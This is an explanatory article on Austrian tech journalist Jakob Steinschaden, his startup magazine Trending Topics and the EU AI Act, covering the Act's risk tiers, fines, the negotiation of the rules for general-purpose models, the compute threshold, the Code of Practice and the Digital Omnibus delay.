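# Jakob Steinschaden on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

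## Who Jakob Steinschaden is and what the EU AI Act does

Jakob Steinschaden is an Austrian technology journalist. He is the co-founder and editor in chief of Trending Topics, a Vienna online magazine that covers startups and their investors. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets conditions for selling and using AI in the EU, so it directly affects the companies his magazine covers.

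### Steinschaden and Trending Topics

Before the magazine, Steinschaden worked as a journalist on internet topics and wrote two books in German. *Phänomen Facebook* (2010) is about the social network and, according to its subtitle, how a website turns our lives upside down. *Digitaler Frühling* (2012) is about digital society more broadly, including the question in its subtitle of whether whoever has the net also has the power. Both came out roughly a decade before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. They suggest a long interest in how technology companies affect public life, but they don't show his opinion of the Act.

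Steinschaden founded Trending Topics with Bastian Kellhofer and handles the editorial side of the business. *Bastian Kellhofer*, an undated profile, lists Kellhofer's main tasks as building up the company and increasing its revenue. Kellhofer had previously run the relaunch of the business magazine *Cash Flow*, started a content agency and spent five years in editorial work at the News publishing group.

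ECN's *Trending Topics*, an entry on the website of an Austrian entrepreneurship network, includes the magazine's description of itself as one of the leading innovation portals in the German-speaking world. This is the publisher's claim, not a measured ranking. Startups, crypto, sustainability and mobility are listed first among its subjects, and AI falls under everything else that matters to the innovation scene. The magazine has an English-language edition, read mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, and a sister site on sustainability, Tech & Nature. The publisher also produces videos, magazines and a podcast, and holds events for decision-makers from startups and larger companies.

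Some of the magazine's income comes from business partners. Companies pay for sponsored series of articles on a theme, and affiliate links earn the magazine a commission when a reader buys something. Trade publications often finance themselves this way. Companies that sponsor technology coverage may have their own views on AI regulation, but only reading an article could show whether it favours them.

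In June 2025 newsrooms.ai, a Vienna company that sells AI software for producing articles and corporate texts, bought the magazine. According to EU-Startups' *Startup-focused publication Trending Topics acquired by Vienna-based AI company newsrooms.ai* (2025), the software was already generating more than 1,000 articles a month before its official launch. Its core technology is "generative engine optimisation", which adapts online content for chatbots and AI search engines such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. The tool supports models including Anthropic's Claude and those from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, according to a project record at FFG, the Austrian research funding agency. When newsrooms.ai raised €750,000 that October, Tech.eu's *Austrian startup newsrooms raises €750K to transform AI-driven content creation* (2025) described Steinschaden and Kellhofer as part of its founding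 team.

Steinschaden therefore writes about AI while belonging to a company that sells it. In a comment on the takeover quoted by EU-Startups, he called generative AI "the new foundation of digital communication" and welcomed the speed of its development. A founder announcing a merger has good reason to sound enthusiastic. The remark is also about the adoption of AI, so it doesn't show whether he wants strict rules for the technology or hardly any.

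His commentary takes several forms, which differ in how much they show of his own views. A news report mostly relays what officials and companies have said or done. In an analysis he selects and interprets, and in an opinion piece he argues for a position. Podcasts and newsletters mix these, and a pointed question to a podcast guest may only be meant to get a good answer. An unsigned article is evidence about the magazine rather than about him. An initial search for his writing on the AI Act found one article on trendingtopics.eu, with no confirmed byline, and no accessible text on AI regulation under his own name. This result reflects the limits of the search more than the amount he has written, but it limits what can be attributed to him.

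### Four levels of risk

The Act has two aims, which sometimes conflict. RTR's *AI Act*, a guide by Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, summarises them from the law's first article. One is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from harmful effects of AI. The other is to improve the EU's internal market and support innovation. Much of the argument over the law is about whether the first aim has undermined the second.

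In *AI Act*, its overview of the law, the European Commission begins its case for special legislation by noting that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Someone turned down for a job or a public benefit may then have no way to tell whether they were treated unfairly. The Commission considers the protection under existing law insufficient.

The Act ties duties to how AI is used, so the same technique can be free of special duties in one product and heavily regulated in another. The Commission sorts the uses into four levels of risk.

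The Act bans AI uses that pose an **unacceptable risk**. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of their score. Others include emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. The Act originally banned eight practices. A ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

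**High-risk** systems are legal but come with the heaviest duties. Credit scoring and software that sorts CVs for an employer are typical cases. A system can fall into this class if it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education or access to essential services. It can also count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that is covered by the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I. The provider has to run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

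A startup's duties under the Act depend heavily on whether its product counts as high-risk. The Act exempts systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts application forms into a common format may therefore be exempt. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks the applicants must meet the high-risk duties.

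For **limited-risk** systems, the main duty is transparency. Chatbot providers must inform users that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or audio must mark the output in a form that other software can detect.

The Act places no specific obligations on **minimal-risk** systems. *Der AI Act* (2025), a short guide from the German vendor handz.on, lists spam filters and AI in video games as examples. The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk.

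### Who has to comply

Most duties under the EU AI Act fall on providers or deployers. According to the Austrian trade magazine Report, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, while a deployer uses a system professionally, on its own account and at its own risk. Private use is exempt. To meet the legal definition, a provider must also put the system on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The Act also covers providers outside Europe that sell in the EU. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers have duties of their own.

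In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and has most of the obligations. The employer that buys the tool is the deployer, and has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. An employer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. Report also warned Austrian companies that AI can enter an organisation even if management has never started an AI project.

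Steinschaden's own company, newsrooms.ai, builds and sells a product based on models provided by OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Under the Act's definitions, newsrooms.ai would be the provider of an AI system, and a publisher that drafts articles with the product would be a deployer. A text generator of this kind would normally belong to the limited-risk level, one of the lighter parts of the law. A rule aimed at publishers also requires anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom with working editors can usually meet that condition.

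General-purpose models do not fit the four levels, because the levels depend on a system's purpose and these models have many. The same model may draft advertisements and help to screen job applicants. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives this versatility as the reason for regulating them separately, since many other systems, in Europe and elsewhere, are built on them. The Act therefore has a chapter for general-purpose models alone. It sets duties for their providers, and further duties for providers of the most advanced models, which could pose what the law calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm.

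### Fines and the original timetable

The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, apply to the banned practices. Breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and the same limits apply to providers of general-purpose models. Companies that give authorities incorrect information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%.

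For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two numbers, with turnover measured worldwide, so a group with €1 billion in sales could pay up to €70 million for a banned practice. handz.on notes that lower amounts apply to startups and other small and medium-sized firms. For them, the limit is the lower of the two numbers, so a startup with €2 million in turnover would face a fine of at most €140,000 for the same offence. That could still ruin a company that depends on investors' money, but a report that gives only the headline figure of €35 million misleads the founders who read a startup magazine.

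The duties were to arrive in stages over three years. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Act* and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, overviews by two international law firms, set out the original dates:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses; duty to ensure AI literacy among staff |
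| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models; supervisory authorities; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I |

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but at first they applied only to new models. Providers of models already on the market had two more years to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026, when Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported on the change.

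For most startups the important date was 2 August 2026, when companies selling hiring or credit software were due to meet all the high-risk duties. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

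## His coverage of the AI Act's negotiation and its rules for general-purpose models

Without a signed article by Steinschaden on the AI Act or its Code of Practice, the closest evidence of his coverage is two episodes of his magazine's podcast, *Trending Topics Tech Talk*. One, featuring a lawyer who had followed the talks, appeared just after negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The other is an undated interview with Gabriele Mazzini, whom the magazine calls the Act's architect at the European Commission. The episode descriptions don't name the interviewer, so Steinschaden may not have asked the questions.

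Both guests could speak about a law that had changed a great deal since its first draft, mainly because of one product.

### A product safety law meets ChatGPT

The Commission published its proposal, with 85 articles and nine annexes, on 21 April 2021. Rainer Palmstorfer, who teaches European law in Linz, classes it as product safety law. Laws of this type start from what a product is for. A lift manufacturer knows what the lift will do, so it can list what might go wrong and test for it before the sale. The rules for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, follow the same logic. That logic fails for language models with many uses. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) points out that the 2021 proposal did not precisely address them.

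This gap attracted much more attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot soon had an estimated 100 million users, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). By then the law was well advanced. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position within a week of the release. Its text covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the detailed duties later.

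The Parliament had another six months, and its position of June 2023 contained 771 amendments. Some of them placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the term then used for roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks and check the quality of their training data, whatever product the model ended up in. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

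The Parliament, Council and Commission then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations called the trilogue. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and spoke for the governments. It supported a compromise with the Parliament under which only "high-impact" foundation models would face the stricter rules.

### Three governments against binding rules

The compromise nearly failed on 9 November 2023 in a technical telecommunications committee of the Council. Several governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes this to a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their national AI companies. Bareis (2023), writing shortly before the final round of talks, dates the deadlock one day later but names the same three countries.

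On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Table.Media, 2023) instead of untested legal norms. Developers would have to commit to a code, but the AI Act itself would contain no rules for their models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There would be no fines at first for breaking the code.

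Most European AI startups build their products on someone else's model, but Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were training their own, so the new duties would apply to them directly. According to Taylor Wessing, both feared a massive competitive disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also objected on principle. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, and nobody proposes to regulate the language. In his view, a language model was only a more abstract way of programming a computer, so the law should regulate how people use it.

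The comparison works for deliberate misuse but is weaker for faults that come with the model. Someone who writes malware in C creates the harm themselves, but a startup that builds hiring software on a language model inherits any bias from its training and usually cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. If the model's developer has no duties, the startup alone has to answer for the result. A startup magazine has readers on both sides of this question. A rule that burdens Mistral may help a small company in Vienna that uses its model, so describing the dispute as one between Brussels and "European startups" is misleading.

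In its case for the law, the European Commission argues that unresolved risks to safety and fundamental rights create legal uncertainty, which may itself slow the uptake of AI.

The cost of the rules was also in dispute. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, put expected compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs for models below the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. That would be about €100,000 for a model that cost €10 million to develop. The article concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay it. The estimate dates from 13 December 2023, before the text was final, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. It also gives little indication of delays, or of the demands on managers' time in a company with a few dozen employees.

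Mistral's practice of releasing models openly complicated the matter further. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can download and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. The Verfassungsblog article argues that open models are valuable as a counterweight to monopolies but raise serious public safety concerns once they become powerful enough. Its example is Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released the same week as the AI Act deal.

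Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, was among the critics of self-regulation. At Science Media Center Germany's (2023) briefing on 7 December, while the talks were still under way, he said the Act was in better shape than anyone had expected two days before, because negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models. Seven weeks later, in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), he said the makers of foundation models could bear the Act's costs, but that small firms would find them a hurdle. If he is right, the November dispute centred on the companies best able to afford compliance.

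### The deal and the magazine's podcast

The negotiators reached their deal on the evening of Friday, 8 December 2023. Taylor Wessing counts 36 hours of intensive negotiations, while Schwartmann and Köhler, in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*, write that the talks lasted almost three days. The two figures can both be right because the talks included a long break.

Foundation models stayed in the law under a tiered regime. All of them would have transparency duties, and the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reported stronger regulation for those considered "systemic". Negotiators told the press that the rules would cover only finished models, not those still under development. The Parliament thus got binding rules, while the three governments got a high threshold for the strict tier and relief for open-source models. Their code of conduct also remained, but as a way to show compliance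 with the law rather than a replacement for it.

Trending Topics covered the deal within days. The description of *AI Act: The Good, the Bad & The Ugly* begins with the cheering in Brussels over the weekend, then discusses what the regulation will mean for AI startups, other companies and people in creative work. The guest is Jeannette Gorzala, a lawyer who specialises in AI and had followed the Act's development in detail. The listed topics include what the deal had left open.

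The question was sensible because the deal was less secure than the celebrations suggested. Genna reports that the dispute over foundation models caused uncertainty until 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the text. The Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. After the Council's final approval, the law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to both Freshfields and DLA Piper. It entered into force 20 days later.

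The second episode, Trending Topics' *AI Act Architect*, was recorded at the TED AI conference in Vienna and takes a harder line of questioning. The magazine introduces it with what it describes as a common criticism, that the US leads in innovation and the EU in regulation, but doesn't endorse that view. It adds that AI entrepreneurs have called the Act a catastrophe for Europe, and asks how Mazzini responds.

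The episode's title, "What we Have in Place Now is Way More Than Enough", quotes its guest, Mazzini. On its own, the line could be a defence of the existing rules or a warning against adding to them. Either way, it is Mazzini's opinion and not evidence of Steinschaden's view of the AI Act, although the headline shows what the magazine thought would interest its readers.

### What providers of general-purpose models have to do

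The final law has four basic duties for companies that provide general-purpose models:

- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting publishers and artists who have reserved their rights against text and data mining.
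- They must publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the Commission.

The law addresses the hiring startup's problem by requiring model providers to give information to companies further down the chain. Steinschaden's own company, newsrooms.ai, builds on other companies' models and would normally receive this information. A company that changes a model substantially can become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Ordinary fine-tuning by a startup uses far less.

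Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. The reasoning is that outsiders can examine such a model. Developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, since publishing a model's parameters doesn't show which books or articles it was trained on. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

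| Duty | Ordinary models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, security | No | No | Yes |

The last row lists the heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it produce something dangerous. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

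### The compute threshold

The Act identifies the models this kind of rule applies to by the amount of computation used to train them. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a German summary of the law, says that the Act regulates models in tiers according to their computing power. More exactly, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as one addition or multiplication). Computation used to run the model after training doesn't count toward this threshold.

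Outsiders can estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change, which gives the factor of six.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text comes to 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The amount of training data also matters, so the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

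For models like Mixtral, which use only part of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters should be used in the formula. A journalist who multiplies by the total will get too high a figure.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the strict tier, based on its capabilities or number of users, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

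The threshold lets developers predict before training whether a model will exceed it. But it is only a rough measure of danger, because better data and training methods let developers get more capability out of the same computation, and a model can also improve after training by spending longer on each answer. In 2023 the threshold was close to the computation used to train the largest American models, and the smaller European ones fell below it. This made the compromise easier for Mistral and Aleph Alpha to accept, but a European company that catches up with the leaders will cross the threshold too.

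### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms and does not explain, for instance, how thorough a model evaluation has to be. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant to fill in such details. It is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't follow it have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

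*Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. Providers of new models then had about three weeks before the rules took effect. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and a third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Jackson's examples of such models are ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, though strictly the duties attach to the model behind ChatGPT and not to the chatbot. Llama's inclusion shows that the open-source exemption doesn't release developers from the stricter duties for these models.

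Company reactions changed quickly that month. When the code of practice was published, Google and OpenAI said they were reviewing it, and Mistral did not respond to a request for comment, according to a press report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, a request the Commission declined. Mistral then agreed to sign the code, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Aleph Alpha followed on 29 July, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

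Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) also lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM among the 26 early signatories as of 1 August. So both companies at the centre of the 2023 dispute ended up supporting a code that supplements binding law. Signing was probably the easier way to meet duties that applied anyway, so it doesn't prove that they had changed their minds.

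Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in a statement quoted by datenrecht.ch that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The complaint about scope is a serious one, since a voluntary document can become a standard that regulators expect everyone to meet. But Meta could have signed only part of the Code, because the Commission had already clarified, as MLex noted, that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta also remained subject to all of the Act's duties after it declined the Code's commitments.

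For the first year there was little risk in either choice, because the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026.

On 31 July 2026, the eve of enforcement, MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reported that nearly 200 organisations, including Meta, had signed a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code is separate from the similarly named one on general-purpose models, and Meta's signature does not reverse its 2025 refusal to sign that one. The labelling code's signatories are also much more varied. The European Commission's list includes Lufthansa and several news sites as well as the model developers. The labelling code is more relevant than the general-purpose one to the daily work of a publisher like Trending Topics, whose owner sells software that writes articles.

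## His view of regulation and innovation in Europe and Austria

Steinschaden's views on innovation, Austria's preparations and the Digital Omnibus cannot be traced from 2021 to 2026 because there is no signed text by him on the AI Act. The closest thing is a criticism his magazine put to Gabriele Mazzini, that the US leads in innovation and the EU in regulation.

Spelled out, the critics' argument runs like this:

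1. The US has more successful AI companies than the EU.
2. The EU regulates AI more heavily than the US.
3. Therefore regulation is holding European AI companies back.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if European companies would keep up with American ones under lighter rules, but other differences between the two economies could explain the gap. If the argument is about the AI Act, the timing is also a problem. American companies were already ahead when the Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the duties for high-risk systems, the heaviest that most startups could face, still don't apply. So far those duties can only have cost companies money in preparation, or deterred founders and investors who expected them.

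### What holds European AI companies back

Compliance costs are hardest on small companies because much of the work doesn't shrink with the size of the business. A risk management system takes similar effort whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand. Suppose the work costs €200,000. A startup with €2 million in annual sales would spend 10% of its revenue on it, while a group with €1 billion would spend only 0.02%. But this applies only to companies with high-risk products, so it is a poor guide to the costs of a startup that sells a text generator.

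Legal uncertainty can harm companies even when the duties turn out to be cheap to meet. In an interview in the German regional newspaper MOZ, *Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Janis Hecker of the digital industry association Bitkom called it the biggest problem with the Act. Bitkom speaks for companies that have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint has a concrete basis. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to define that in terms an engineer can test. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement. Without the standard, a startup has to decide for itself what is appropriate and perhaps defend the decision to a regulator years later, a risk its investors can't easily price.

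The lack of capital and computing power is harder to blame on the law. The 70-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the compute threshold takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, would need about 4.4 million hours. At an assumed rent of €2 per hour, a single training run would cost almost €9 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. The €750,000 that newsrooms.ai raised in 2025 would cover less than a tenth of that, so a startup of this size has to build on someone else's model whatever the AI Act requires.

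A single company can mostly solve a shortage of computing power with money, by renting chips abroad, but for Europe as a whole the shortage also creates dependence. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, argues that the EU needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, is also concerned with digital sovereignty in *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, but puts more weight on the rules. It argues that regulation is not an end in itself and has to create a competitive market in which companies can innovate. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because funding data centres and making laws clearer address different problems.

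Some of the delay comes from data protection law. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports on research finding that these rules slow the introduction of large AI models in Europe. The main EU law in this field, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is separate from the AI Act and has applied since 2018. A late launch can hurt a Vienna startup that builds on such a model, because its American competitors can use the model first, but relaxing the AI Act would not necessarily shorten the delay.

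### What companies told researchers in 2025

The most direct evidence on how regulation affects companies comes from the white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews of 38 to 55 minutes about general-purpose AI and high-risk systems. The paper concludes that companies struggled most with overlaps between EU laws rather than with the AI Act itself, particularly where the Act meets the rules for medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often found it hard to work out which rules applied to a given use and how to show compliance with several sets of rules at once.

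Software that looks for tumours in X-ray images shows how the overlap arises. EU law on medical devices already requires the manufacturer to manage risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. If an outside body has to assess the device, the AI Act generally treats the software as high-risk and adds its own requirements on the same subjects. The manufacturer may combine the paperwork, but it still has to check that the documents satisfy both laws, which differ in terms and purpose, and find an assessor qualified for both.

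This finding is less favourable to the Act than it first appears, because makers of medical software already had other laws to follow when the Act was added. A company that complains about the combination may well be complaining about what the Act added. The interviews do count against the simpler claim that the Act would be unbearable on its own, and they suggest that lawmakers could help companies by aligning the laws without giving up the protections in any of them.

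Interviews like these are good for learning where a company gets stuck and why, which a tick-box survey would probably miss. They can't show how common a problem is across Europe, or how much faster a company would have grown under other rules. They also leave out would-be founders who never started a company or who moved abroad first. Nobody interviewed in 2025 had worked under the high-risk duties, so their comments on those duties were about preparation and expectations. Managers also have some reason to stress the burdens of regulation.

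Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the full version of the study, also describes failures on the authorities' side. Work on key standards and guidelines was progressing slowly, many member states were late in setting up their enforcement authorities, and it was unclear in several areas how national and European bodies would coordinate. These problems could lead countries to apply the law differently, which would undo one of the main advantages of a single regulation for startups that want to sell across the EU.

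### Burden or selling point

The case that the Act burdens small companies is strongest when these causes are combined. A startup has limited money from investors. If it spends six months finding out whether its product is high-risk, it has to keep paying salaries, and a large competitor with a legal department can use the time to win the startup's customers. Exemptions and lower fines don't help much, because the startup needs advice before it knows whether they apply.

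Supporters of the Act reply that clear rules create trust, and trust creates demand. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said at a conference in autumn 2026 that regulation which favours innovation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Jenkinson (2026), in *The EU AI Act isn't a buzz-kill*, a guest opinion piece for a startup publication, expects the law to separate good AI from bad rather than harm Europe's competitiveness.

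An employer that buys hiring software usually can't tell whether it treats applicants fairly. If all vendors promise fairness and nobody can check, a careful vendor has higher costs but can't charge more. A mandatory assessment can solve this problem if it distinguishes good products from bad ones. If it mostly rewards companies that are good at paperwork, the careful vendor gains nothing. No hiring software has yet had to pass the AI Act's assessment, so neither outcome has been observed.

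Elaheh Momeni, who co-founded and jointly runs the AI company eMentalist, makes an Austrian version of the argument in *Der EU AI Act ist eine Pflichtlektüre für alle* (Momeni, 2026), a guest comment in the trade paper medianet. She writes that trust is becoming a competitive advantage and that the aim is not to slow innovation. She sensibly advises companies to use the coming months to record which AI applications they use. But she also says companies must document all such tools exactly, and the Act contains no general duty to do this for ordinary office use. A small firm that follows her stricter reading may pay for more compliance than the law requires.

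The Vienna startup Daiki sells software that helps companies comply with rules like the AI Act, and its market exists largely because of them. That doesn't settle whether the Act is good for the Austrian economy, because Daiki's income is a compliance cost for its customers. The benefit comes from sharing the work of interpreting the rules. If one vendor does it once and sells the result to a hundred companies, each should pay less than it would for its own lawyers. Lighter or later duties would reduce the pressure on companies to buy Daiki's software, and a journalist who quotes such a vendor on the merits of the law should mention that interest.

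### Austria's preparations

Austrian companies can take their questions to the AI Service Desk at the regulator RTR. The desk opened in 2024, well before most of the Act applied. It also answers questions from the public and publishes guidance, including the guide to the law cited earlier. A founder can ask whether a chatbot needs a notice, for example, but the desk doesn't approve products, and its advice can't replace a decision by the authority that will enforce the law.

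Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. At least one has to supervise the market, which includes investigating products and ordering companies to fix or withdraw them. Another has to appoint the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Austria missed the deadline, like many other countries, so startups there couldn't ask their future inspector how strictly it would apply the rules.

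The planned regulatory sandbox is meant to narrow this gap. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests its AI system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan, before putting it on the market. Small companies from the EU get priority access, generally free of charge. The authority won't fine participants for breaking the Act during the test if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm to others. At the end they receive a report they can use as evidence of compliance. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or with other states.

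A sandbox is most useful for companies that don't know how the law applies to them. It provides no capital, and the number of places depends on how many qualified staff the authority can assign. A few Austrian startups could benefit greatly, but the rest would see little difference unless the authority publishes what it learns.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a final date in case these took too long. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates and reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

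| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| In regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The main practical reason was that companies could not be expected to meet requirements whose standards didn't exist yet. The political reason was competitiveness, which had become a higher priority for the EU after Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, published his report on it in September 2024.

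Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, report that the amendment weakened and delayed duties for industry but also banned sexualised deepfakes. On 31 July, Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that further parts of the Act were about to take effect, while important ones had been put off.

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Gstrein, in *The EU AI Act*, objected that the EU's proposal lacked vision and threatened the constitutional governance of AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has mainly gained time.

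Raposo's objection is hard to rebut on startups' behalf. A company that found the requirements too expensive in 2026 will face much the same problem in December 2027, unless better standards make compliance cheaper by then. The EU also added to the uncertainty the change was meant to reduce, because the amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. For months, a company selling hiring software had to either pay for compliance it might not need yet or count on the amendment passing in time.

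For another 16 months, the delay leaves people assessed by these systems, such as applicants whom software ranks and rejects, without the protections that the high-risk rules were meant to provide. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A later start therefore leaves more systems outside the rules even after they take effect, and gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027.

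Whether the delay was worth this depends on how the authorities use it. Uuk reports that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Extra time is of limited use to companies if the offices that should advise and supervise them are understaffed.

There is no claim of Steinschaden's to test here, so the postponement is relevant only to the critics his magazine cited to Mazzini, whom it partly supports. EU lawmakers accepted that the original timetable was unworkable for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready, but that doesn't explain why Europe lags behind the US. The delay may still help to test the critics' larger claim about that lag, because it relieves companies that make hiring or credit software and does little for those whose products were never high-risk. If fear of the high-risk duties was holding back investment,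 money should now flow faster into the first group than into the second. If both groups remain equally short of funds, lack of capital becomes the more likely explanation.
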